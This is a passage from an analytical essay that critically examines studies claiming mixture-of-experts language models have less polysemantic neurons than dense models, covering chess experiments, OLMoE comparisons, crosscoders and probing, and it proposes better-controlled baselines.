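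ReLU alone accounts for 0.095 of the 0.106 gain in reconstruction. With the new router, replacing GELU with ReLU cuts the average number of nonzero activations from about 4,091 to about 166. This somewhat overstates the change, because GELU turns most negative inputs into small negative numbers, which count as nonzero although the scores treat them as off. With ReLU, switching from the standard router to the new one roughly halves the number, from about 313 to about 166, and raises each score by about 0.01.

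ReLU had the opposite effect in the dense model, where it lowered reconstruction by 0.027. The number of neurons may explain the difference. Sparse neurons may be precise but miss many cases, which does little harm to reconstruction if other neurons detect those cases. A layer with 16,384 neurons has more neurons that could do this than a layer with 4,096. This explanation would fit the sparsity study, where larger models gained more. If so, a wide dense ReLU layer might reconstruct the board as well as MoE-X does. A fair test therefore needs two dense layers of 16,384 neurons, one with GELU to compare with Switch and one with ReLU to compare with MoE-X.

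### Starting from trained weights

MoE-X also had a head start because Yang and colleagues initialized it with the weights of a trained dense model, a method called upcycling. They argue that an expert trained from scratch is at a disadvantage because it learns from only a fraction of the tokens. To measure the effect of upcycling, they also trained MoE-X from scratch and continued training the dense model.

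| | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X from dense weights | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The dense model that trained for longer is the right baseline for the upcycled MoE-X, since both build on earlier training. Against this baseline, the upcycled model's lead falls from 0.072 to 0.051 on coverage and from 0.232 to 0.166 on reconstruction. MoE-X trained from scratch reconstructs the board slightly less well than the same baseline, so most of the upcycled model's advantage on reconstruction depends on how training begins. Neither the capacity explanation nor the routing explanation predicts this.

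It is unclear whether Switch was also upcycled from dense weights. Yang and colleagues mention upcycling only for MoE-X, but Switch's scores are identical to those of the version with GELU experts and a standard router, so the two are presumably the same model. If that model was upcycled, the ReLU comparison is fair. If it was trained from scratch, it beats MoE-X trained from scratch on both scores (0.424 against 0.398, and 0.734 against 0.657), and the gains attributed to ReLU came from the dense weights.

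Settling these questions would take little compute, since a chess model with 16,384 neurons per layer has about 143 million parameters outside the embeddings. Training it with each activation function, on the same schedule as the MoEs, would supply the missing baselines. Yang and colleagues report only one score per model, so repeating each run with several seeds would show whether differences as small as the 0.004 gap in coverage between Switch and MoE-X are larger than the variation between seeds.

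### More active experts

The plot with one, two and four active experts also provides evidence about routing sparsity. Yang and colleagues appear to have kept eight experts throughout, so the number of stored neurons stays at 16,384 while the number in use rises from 2,048 to 8,192. Both scores improved as more experts ran, but they should have fallen if sparser routing made neurons cleaner.

However, coverage is higher for experts that run often. If each of eight experts has a perfect detector for the same feature, like the eight fraction neurons earlier, each detector has an F1 of only 0.22 when one expert runs at a time. The F1 rises to 0.40 with two experts active and 0.67 with four, although the detectors are equally clean. Reconstruction avoids this problem because it combines detectors. However, each expert also trains on more tokens when more experts run, which could raise both scores.

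### MoEs that scored below the dense model

Three other MoEs in the same comparison did worse than the dense GELU model on both scores.

| | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.283 | 0.482 |

In PEER, every expert is a single neuron. To search a huge number of experts quickly, PEER arranges them in a grid and computes one score per row and one per column. An expert's score is the sum of its row and column scores, so the expert in row 32 and column 49 shares part of its score with every other expert in that row or column.

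*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) builds experts from shared parts. Pairing 512 parts of one kind with 512 of another gives 262,144 possible experts per layer. The horizontal version joins one expert's input weights to another's output weights, and the vertical version joins two half-sized groups of neurons. In both versions, 512 nominal experts share each neuron, so the number of experts is a poor guide to the number of neurons in the layer.

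Yang and colleagues suggest that this grid is the problem, because it ties the experts' gates together and keeps experts from working independently. This is a hypothesis, and they did not test either design with an ordinary router. Undertraining, which they also discuss, is another possible explanation, at least for PEER, because each of its many experts is a single neuron that may process few tokens. The comparison doesn't report how many neurons these models store. If PEER stored more than 4,096 per layer, as it was designed to do, its low scores show that adding neurons behind a router can fail to produce good detectors, even on a measure that favors wide layers.

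The chess scores are for neurons rather than experts, so they don't directly contradict the claim by Park and colleagues that Monet's experts are monosemantic. Park and colleagues trained Monet models and dense models of similar total size on 100 billion tokens each, including a 1.4-billion-parameter Monet and a 1.3-billion-parameter dense model. They compared the models' performance on benchmarks, where the dense models were slightly ahead on average, but didn't compare their neurons.

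### From chess to text

Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on web text, but matched it less closely to the dense baseline, GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, while the small MoE-X uses 180 million per token and stores about 520 million. Each of its eight experts is as large as GPT-2's entire feed-forward layer, and two run per token, so MoE-X uses twice as many neurons per token as the baseline and stores eight times as many. It also predicts text better, with a perplexity of 19.42 against 22.83 on one test set.

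To score interpretability, the MoE-X study sampled 1,000 neurons at random and tested a language model's descriptions of them, much as Korznikov and colleagues did. Random sampling removes the advantage that wide layers have in best-neuron scores. The small MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small, and a medium version, which uses 555 million parameters per token, did better. But these models differ from GPT-2 Small in stored capacity, computation per token and routing, so the experiment lacks even a baseline matched on active parameters.

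## Judging the language-model comparisons

Most of the evidence on conventional MoE language models comes from three studies published in 2026. All three compare MoEs with dense models that have about as many active parameters, so the MoEs have far more neurons in total. Only Herbst and colleagues also probed a dense model with as many total parameters as an MoE, and they conclude from that comparison that routing matters more than capacity. The comparison supports the narrower claim that having seven billion parameters isn't enough to give a dense model neurons that score as well as OLMoE's.

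### Six pairs of models

Herbst and colleagues probed six MoEs and six dense models for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX concepts (such as being inside a denominator), 20 code concepts (such as being inside a function definition) and 10 simple properties of the text (such as containing a digit). They paired each MoE with a dense model of similar active size, from the same family where one was available. The dimensions they list for each model give the number of neurons on each side of the comparison.

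| MoE | Dense partner | Neurons, MoE | Neurons, dense | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Llama-3.2-3B | 4.69 million | 0.23 million | 20 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-4B | 4.72 million | 0.35 million | 13 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.84 million | 0.23 million | 12 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Ministral-3-3B | 2.21 million | 0.24 million | 9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | OLMo-1B | 1.05 million | 0.13 million | 8 |
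| Mixtral-8x7B | Pythia-12B | 3.67 million | 0.74 million | 5 |

(These counts treat every MoE layer as an expert layer. An ordinary first layer would change them by a few percent.)

The MoEs scored higher in every pair, and the gap was largest with a single neuron (k = 1). Nearly every concept in all four categories had a higher F1 in the MoE, and MoE scores varied less between concepts. Herbst and colleagues plot the average scores on axes that run from 0.80 to 1.00 for the four main pairs and are marked from 0.80 to 0.95 for the OLMo models, so the average gap at k = 1 can hardly be more than 0.2.

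A gap that is largest at k = 1 suggests that the dense models represent the concepts but spread them over more neurons. If they didn't represent the concepts, using 64 neurons wouldn't help. However, the selection bias described earlier can produce the same pattern even when the two models are equally good.

The 95% confidence intervals around the curves indicate how much an average might change with a different set of concepts, but not how much it might change if the developers retrained the model. They are probably also too narrow, because many concepts overlap. For example, fractions, numerators and denominators count as three separate concepts.

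Some of the pairs differ in their training too. The dense Qwen model is listed as a base model, meaning it wasn't trained as an assistant, but its MoE partner isn't listed as one. Herbst and colleagues also loaded Mixtral with 8-bit weights and all the other models with 16-bit weights.

### OLMoE against OLMo-7B

Herbst and colleagues raise the capacity objection themselves and answer it by comparing OLMoE with OLMo-7B, which has the same total number of parameters. OLMoE scores clearly higher. They call this strong evidence that "sparse routing, rather than raw capacity, is the primary driver" of the reduction in polysemanticity. The test is useful because OLMo-7B should have scored about as well as OLMoE if total parameters were all that mattered.

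The conclusion also requires the two models to be alike in most other ways, and they are not.

| | OLMoE | OLMo-7B | Probably favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons stored | 1.05 million | 0.35 million | OLMoE |
| Neurons tested per concept at k = 1 | 1,024 | 32 | OLMoE |
| Tokens in each test | about 156, filtered by the router | 1,250 | OLMoE |
| Tokens for fitting each probe | about 469 | 3,750 | OLMo-7B |
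| Layers | 16 | 32 | OLMo-7B |
| Residual width | 2,048 | 4,096 | Unclear |
| Training tokens | 5.1 trillion | about 2.5 trillion | Unclear |
| Training tokens per neuron | about 0.6 trillion | about 2.5 trillion | Unclear |

OLMo-7B probably benefits from having more layers, because a clean neuron for a concept could appear at more depths. Its probes are also more reliable because they were fitted on more tokens. The net effect of training is hard to guess, because OLMoE was trained on twice as much text, but each of its neurons was trained on only a quarter as much as a neuron in OLMo-7B.

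The difference in the number of neurons is the most serious problem for the conclusion, because it is a difference in capacity that matching total parameters does not remove. Suppose routing has no effect and the score rises by the same amount each time the number of neurons doubles. The number of neurons rises by 1.4 doublings from OLMo-1B to OLMo-7B and by 1.6 from OLMo-7B to OLMoE, so OLMoE's lead over OLMo-7B would be about 1.1 times OLMo-7B's lead over OLMo-1B.

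If neurons per layer matter instead, the two steps are 0.4 and 2.6 doublings, and OLMoE's lead could be six times as large even if routing had no effect. A lead well above that would be hard to explain by neuron count. Herbst and colleagues plot all three models, so they could check both predictions against their scores.

They also stress that OLMo-7B has higher superposition than OLMoE despite having seven times as many active parameters. The capacity explanation is about how many neurons a model has available for its features, not how many of its parameters are active. OLMoE has more available neurons, so this result doesn't count against the explanation.

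The training data could help either model. Given the differences described earlier, the original OLMo mixture would favor OLMo-7B on code concepts and OLMoE on LaTeX concepts. But OLMo-7B has several releases, and Herbst and colleagues do not give the version they used. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, the revised mixture, Dolma 1.7, included arXiv papers and the same code collection as OLMoE's data. The data would therefore be a smaller problem if the model was the later release, trained on Dolma 1.7.

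OLMoE matched or beat OLMo-7B on benchmarks with less than half the training compute. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute this to changes in the data and the training recipe as well as to the experts. In a controlled run, the new data alone clearly improved results on all three benchmarks they show. Better data may also have raised OLMoE's probing scores.

Scores for each category would help test this. Parts of speech occur in any English text, so a lead on those concepts would be hard to attribute to extra LaTeX or code. Herbst and colleagues report each category separately for the pairs matched on active parameters, but average all 58 concepts when they compare OLMoE with OLMo-7B.

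Herbst and colleagues' results also allow a comparison they didn't make, between OLMoE and Pythia-12B. Pythia-12B has more parameters than OLMoE, and OLMoE has only 1.4 times as many neurons as Pythia-12B, compared with three times as many as OLMo-7B. Pythia-12B was also trained on the Pile, the collection from which they took their LaTeX, code and text examples. A large lead for OLMoE over Pythia-12B would be harder to explain by neuron count than its lead over OLMo-7B, although Pythia-12B is an older, weaker model with a different type of neuron.

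### The trend with routing sparsity

Herbst and colleagues also compare the MoEs with each other and report that those with sparser routing have less polysemantic neurons. They expected this partly because of the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues, in which routing sparsity hardly varied at equal total size. In their April 2026 preprint, Herbst and colleagues called polysemanticity "a direct function of the routing sparsity", but in the conference paper they more cautiously describe "a systematic relationship" between the two. In their lay summary they still suggest that the industry's move towards fewer active experts is making AI more transparent by design.

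The plot has four groups, labeled 0.06, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.25. These labels fit the six models if shared experts count as active. GLM-4.7-Flash then has five of 65 experts active, or 0.08, and ERNIE has eight of 66, or 0.12. On this reading, three of the four groups contain a single model.

| Group | Model | Neurons per expert | Experts in the model | Test tokens per routed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
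| 0.06 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 768 | 6,144 | 78 |
| 0.08 | GLM-4.7-Flash | 1,536 | 3,055 | 78 |
| 0.12 | OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 156 |
| 0.12 | ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 1,536 | 1,848 | 117 |
| 0.12 | gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 768 | 156 |
| 0.25 | Mixtral-8x7B | 14,336 | 256 | 313 |

Expert size and number change along with routing sparsity. The sparsest model has the smallest experts and the most of them, while Mixtral has the largest and the fewest. The trend could therefore come from expert size rather than the share of active experts.

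The measurement also favors models with sparser routing, because it takes the best score from a larger number of experts, each tested on fewer tokens. Suppose every expert in both Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral had a true score of 0.9, with independent errors. The best of Qwen's 6,144 experts would score close to 1.00, and the best of Mixtral's 256 about 0.95. This false difference would span half the plot's axis, which runs only from 0.90 to 1.00. Real errors are not independent, so the actual bias is probably smaller, but it would still push the results toward the reported order.

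Mixtral is the only model in the study with a ratio above 0.12. It is also unusual in having 8-bit weights, and Muennighoff and colleagues note reports that its developers started from a trained dense model. Starting this way made a large difference to the scores in the chess experiments. The other models' ratios differ by only a factor of two.

Herbst and colleagues also claim that the gap between MoEs and dense models widens as routing becomes sparser. The plot shows only the MoEs' scores, but the gap also depends on the scores of their dense partners. Those partners differ in quality and in how many fewer neurons they have than the MoEs. Mixtral has five times as many neurons as its partner, while the two sparsest MoEs have 13 and 20 times as many as theirs. The capacity explanation therefore also predicts a widening gap.

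The three models in the 0.12 group have about the same routing sparsity but differ in expert size, expert count and training. If their scores differ from one another as much as the group averages do, routing sparsity is not needed to explain the trend.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues argue that less polysemantic neurons make whole experts interpretable too. They tested every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert, a language model read 20 passages on which the expert contributed strongly to the output and wrote a one-sentence description. A second model then used the description to separate ten new passages for that expert from ten for other experts. Most experts scored above 0.8, and Qwen's often scored above 0.9. One Qwen expert handles Iranian provinces, counties and districts, and one in OLMoE completes the rules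 of role-playing games.

They also tested whether the labels predict what an expert does. For 30 OLMoE experts, they wrote prompts with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. With matching prompts, the expert was usually among the top eight contributors to the target word in its layer. With prompts written for other experts, the router didn't select it in 80% of cases.

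This test has no dense counterpart, so the scores can't show what routing adds. Researchers could create one by dividing a dense layer into blocks of 1,024 neurons and labeling them in the same way. A high score also doesn't mean that an expert does only one thing, because the passages come from its strongest activations.

In one reported failure, the labeling model described an OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e." The label left out the expert's responses to the beginnings of words, file paths and web addresses. That range fits Lasy and colleagues' view that an expert specializes in a collection of separate, narrow features.

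### Counting features with a crosscoder

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared features instead of neurons. They trained two five-layer language models, one dense and one MoE, with the same number of active parameters. They trained both for two epochs on the same roughly one billion tokens, divided equally among arXiv papers, code and simple stories. This removes the differences in training data that complicate comparisons between released models.

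They then trained a crosscoder on the outputs of the third layer. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. For each token, it computes one list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, … and uses it to rebuild the activations of both models:

dense activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

MoE activations ≈ f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + …

Each feature has one direction in the dense model (dᵢ) and one in the MoE (mᵢ). If dᵢ is long and mᵢ is close to zero, the feature helps to rebuild only the dense model's activations. The score for this is

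Δᵢ = ½ × [(‖dᵢ‖ − ‖mᵢ‖)/max(‖dᵢ‖, ‖mᵢ‖) + 1]

It is 0 for a feature found only in the MoE, 0.5 for one with equal lengths in both models and 1 for one found only in the dense model. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations and gave these counts:

| | Δ | Features |
|---|---|---|
| MoE-only | 0 to 0.3 | 910 |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 |
| Dense-only | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 |

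The dense model has 3.5 times as many features of its own as the MoE. The crosscoder study concludes from this, and from how often the features are active, that MoEs develop more specialized, focused representations.

A feature at the 0.3 cutoff counts as "MoE-only" even though its direction in the dense model is 60% as long as its direction in the MoE. The features also did not divide clearly into three groups, so different cutoffs could considerably change the number in each group.

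The "shared" group is also uncertain. An ordinary crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had almost no similarity. The final version reserves some features that must have the same direction in both models, but many of the other shared features still had dissimilar directions, and some had opposite ones. These features may still be shared, because separately trained models can represent the same feature in different directions, so requiring identical directions may suit this pair of models badly.

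The crosscoder's training loss includes the sum of the two models' squared reconstruction errors. If one model has larger activations, reconstructing them well reduces the loss more, so the crosscoder may give that model more features of its own. The counts of model-specific features are comparable only if both models' activations are on the same scale.

The activation frequencies don't clearly support the conclusion about specialization either. MoE-only features were active more often than shared ones, and dense-only features less often. A feature active on more tokens would usually seem less specialized. Chaudhari and colleagues leave it to future work to check what the crosscoder's features mean.

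Even reliable counts would not measure polysemanticity, because the crosscoder reads a layer's output, not its neurons. A model can have few features of its own and still mix them within neurons. Adding a dense model with as many neurons as the MoE would at least show whether the difference in features comes from capacity or routing. Training a five-layer model on a billion tokens would take little compute.

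### The same probe on user preferences

*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, October 2026) repeated the probing comparison with different concepts. Its 20 concepts are preferences a user might state, five each for style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For a concept such as "formal", positive tokens come from responses to requests for a formal style, and negative tokens from responses to requests for another style.

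Islam and colleagues tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, as Herbst and colleagues had, but used newer versions of the first two. They also paired them with different dense models, OLMo-2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-2-13B. The MoEs again scored higher, with a wider gap for the OLMo and Qwen pairs than for Mixtral. The MoEs' lead therefore doesn't depend on the original 58 concepts or on Pythia-12B's different type of neuron.

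The method improves on the earlier one in two ways. Islam and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative tokens, so a probe that labels every token positive scores only 0.5. They also collected about 100,000 tokens per concept instead of 5,000, which gives an average of about 3,100 test tokens per OLMoE expert instead of 156.

These tokens carry less information than the same number of independently sampled tokens would, because each class appears to come from about 100 responses and every token in a response has the same label. A neuron that activates on the topics of a few long responses could be mistaken for a formality detector. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that labeling tokens by a property of the whole response adds noise.

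They also acknowledge that picking the best component favors MoEs, and write that they reduce this bias by selecting on test data and reporting test scores. But selecting and scoring on the same data causes the bias.

The MoE's wide lead over the dense model at k = 1, where the probe uses a single neuron, has been taken as confirmation that the experts' neurons are monosemantic. The lead supports this only if it narrows as k grows. If an MoE leads by as much with 64 neurons as with one, its neurons predict the concept better overall, but the concept isn't more concentrated in single neurons.

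For their second piece of evidence, they trained a crosscoder on each model before and after fine-tuning it to user preferences, and measured how much the features specific to the fine-tuned model also help to explain the original. OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B had less overlap than the dense models from the same families, while Mixtral had more than Llama-2-13B. Low overlap means that fine-tuning added features the original model lacked, but it doesn't show how many features share a neuron.

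Islam and colleagues nearly have both baselines. They compared each MoE's performance with that of a second dense model of similar or larger total size (OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-2-70B), but they did not probe these dense models' neurons. Probing them would need no pretraining and would provide three comparisons like the one between OLMoE and OLMo-7B. Three dense models would be better evidence than one, although the comparisons would still leave differences in neuron count and training data.

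### Released models that would allow a better test

The models that Li and colleagues released are the best candidates for a controlled comparison, because the MoE and dense models share a data source, a type of neuron and a method for setting the learning rate and batch size. They differ mainly in the number of neurons.

Two of their dense models, each with about 2 billion parameters, are especially useful because their losses fall on either side of the best MoE's. The dense model trained with the same compute as the MoE has a loss 0.0064 bits per character higher, and the one trained with nearly twice as much compute has a loss 0.0049 lower. If the MoE's neurons are less polysemantic than those of both dense models, a difference in how well the models predict text is unlikely to be the reason.

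Researchers could also use the collection to test the trend with routing sparsity. In one series, every model has about 2 billion total parameters and 114 billion training tokens, but the share of parameters active on each token varies. Across the whole study, this share runs from 8.7% to 58%. Li and colleagues suggest that experts specialize most when the share is in the range where MoEs beat dense models, roughly 15% to 48%, but they did not test this. If Herbst and colleagues are right, neurons should instead keep becoming less polysemantic as the share falls below that range. Expert size and number may also vary within the series, so researchers would have to report them with the scores.

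These MoEs also allow a comparison within a single model. Each expert layer has a shared expert that runs on every token and is as wide as all the routed experts selected for a token combined. Researchers could score the polysemanticity of shared and routed neurons on the same tokens, and both groups would have the same training data and residual stream. The shared expert probably handles more general features, so a difference wouldn't isolate the effect of routing. But if the routed neurons were no less polysemantic than the shared ones, that would be evidence against a large routing effect.

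While designing OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues also compared models with eight experts and one active, 32 experts and four active, and 64 experts and eight active, all with the same active and total parameters. Going from eight to 32 experts improved scores on two benchmarks by about 10%, but going from 32 to 64 improved results by only 1% to 2%. Comparing the last two models would therefore test the effect of expert size with little change in performance.

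In another experiment, they trained one MoE from scratch and started a second from OLMo-1B's weights. After 500 billion tokens, the two performed about equally well. Comparing their neurons at that point would show whether starting from dense weights matters as much in language models as it seemed to in chess. The paper links to the logs of both experiments, but for this comparison researchers would need the weights or have to repeat the runs.

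OLMoE's intermediate checkpoints are public, at intervals of 5,000 training steps. Probing the checkpoint at about 2.5 trillion training tokens would compare OLMoE with OLMo-7B after the same amount of text. If OLMoE's lead is as large at that checkpoint as at the end of training, its longer training doesn't explain the lead.
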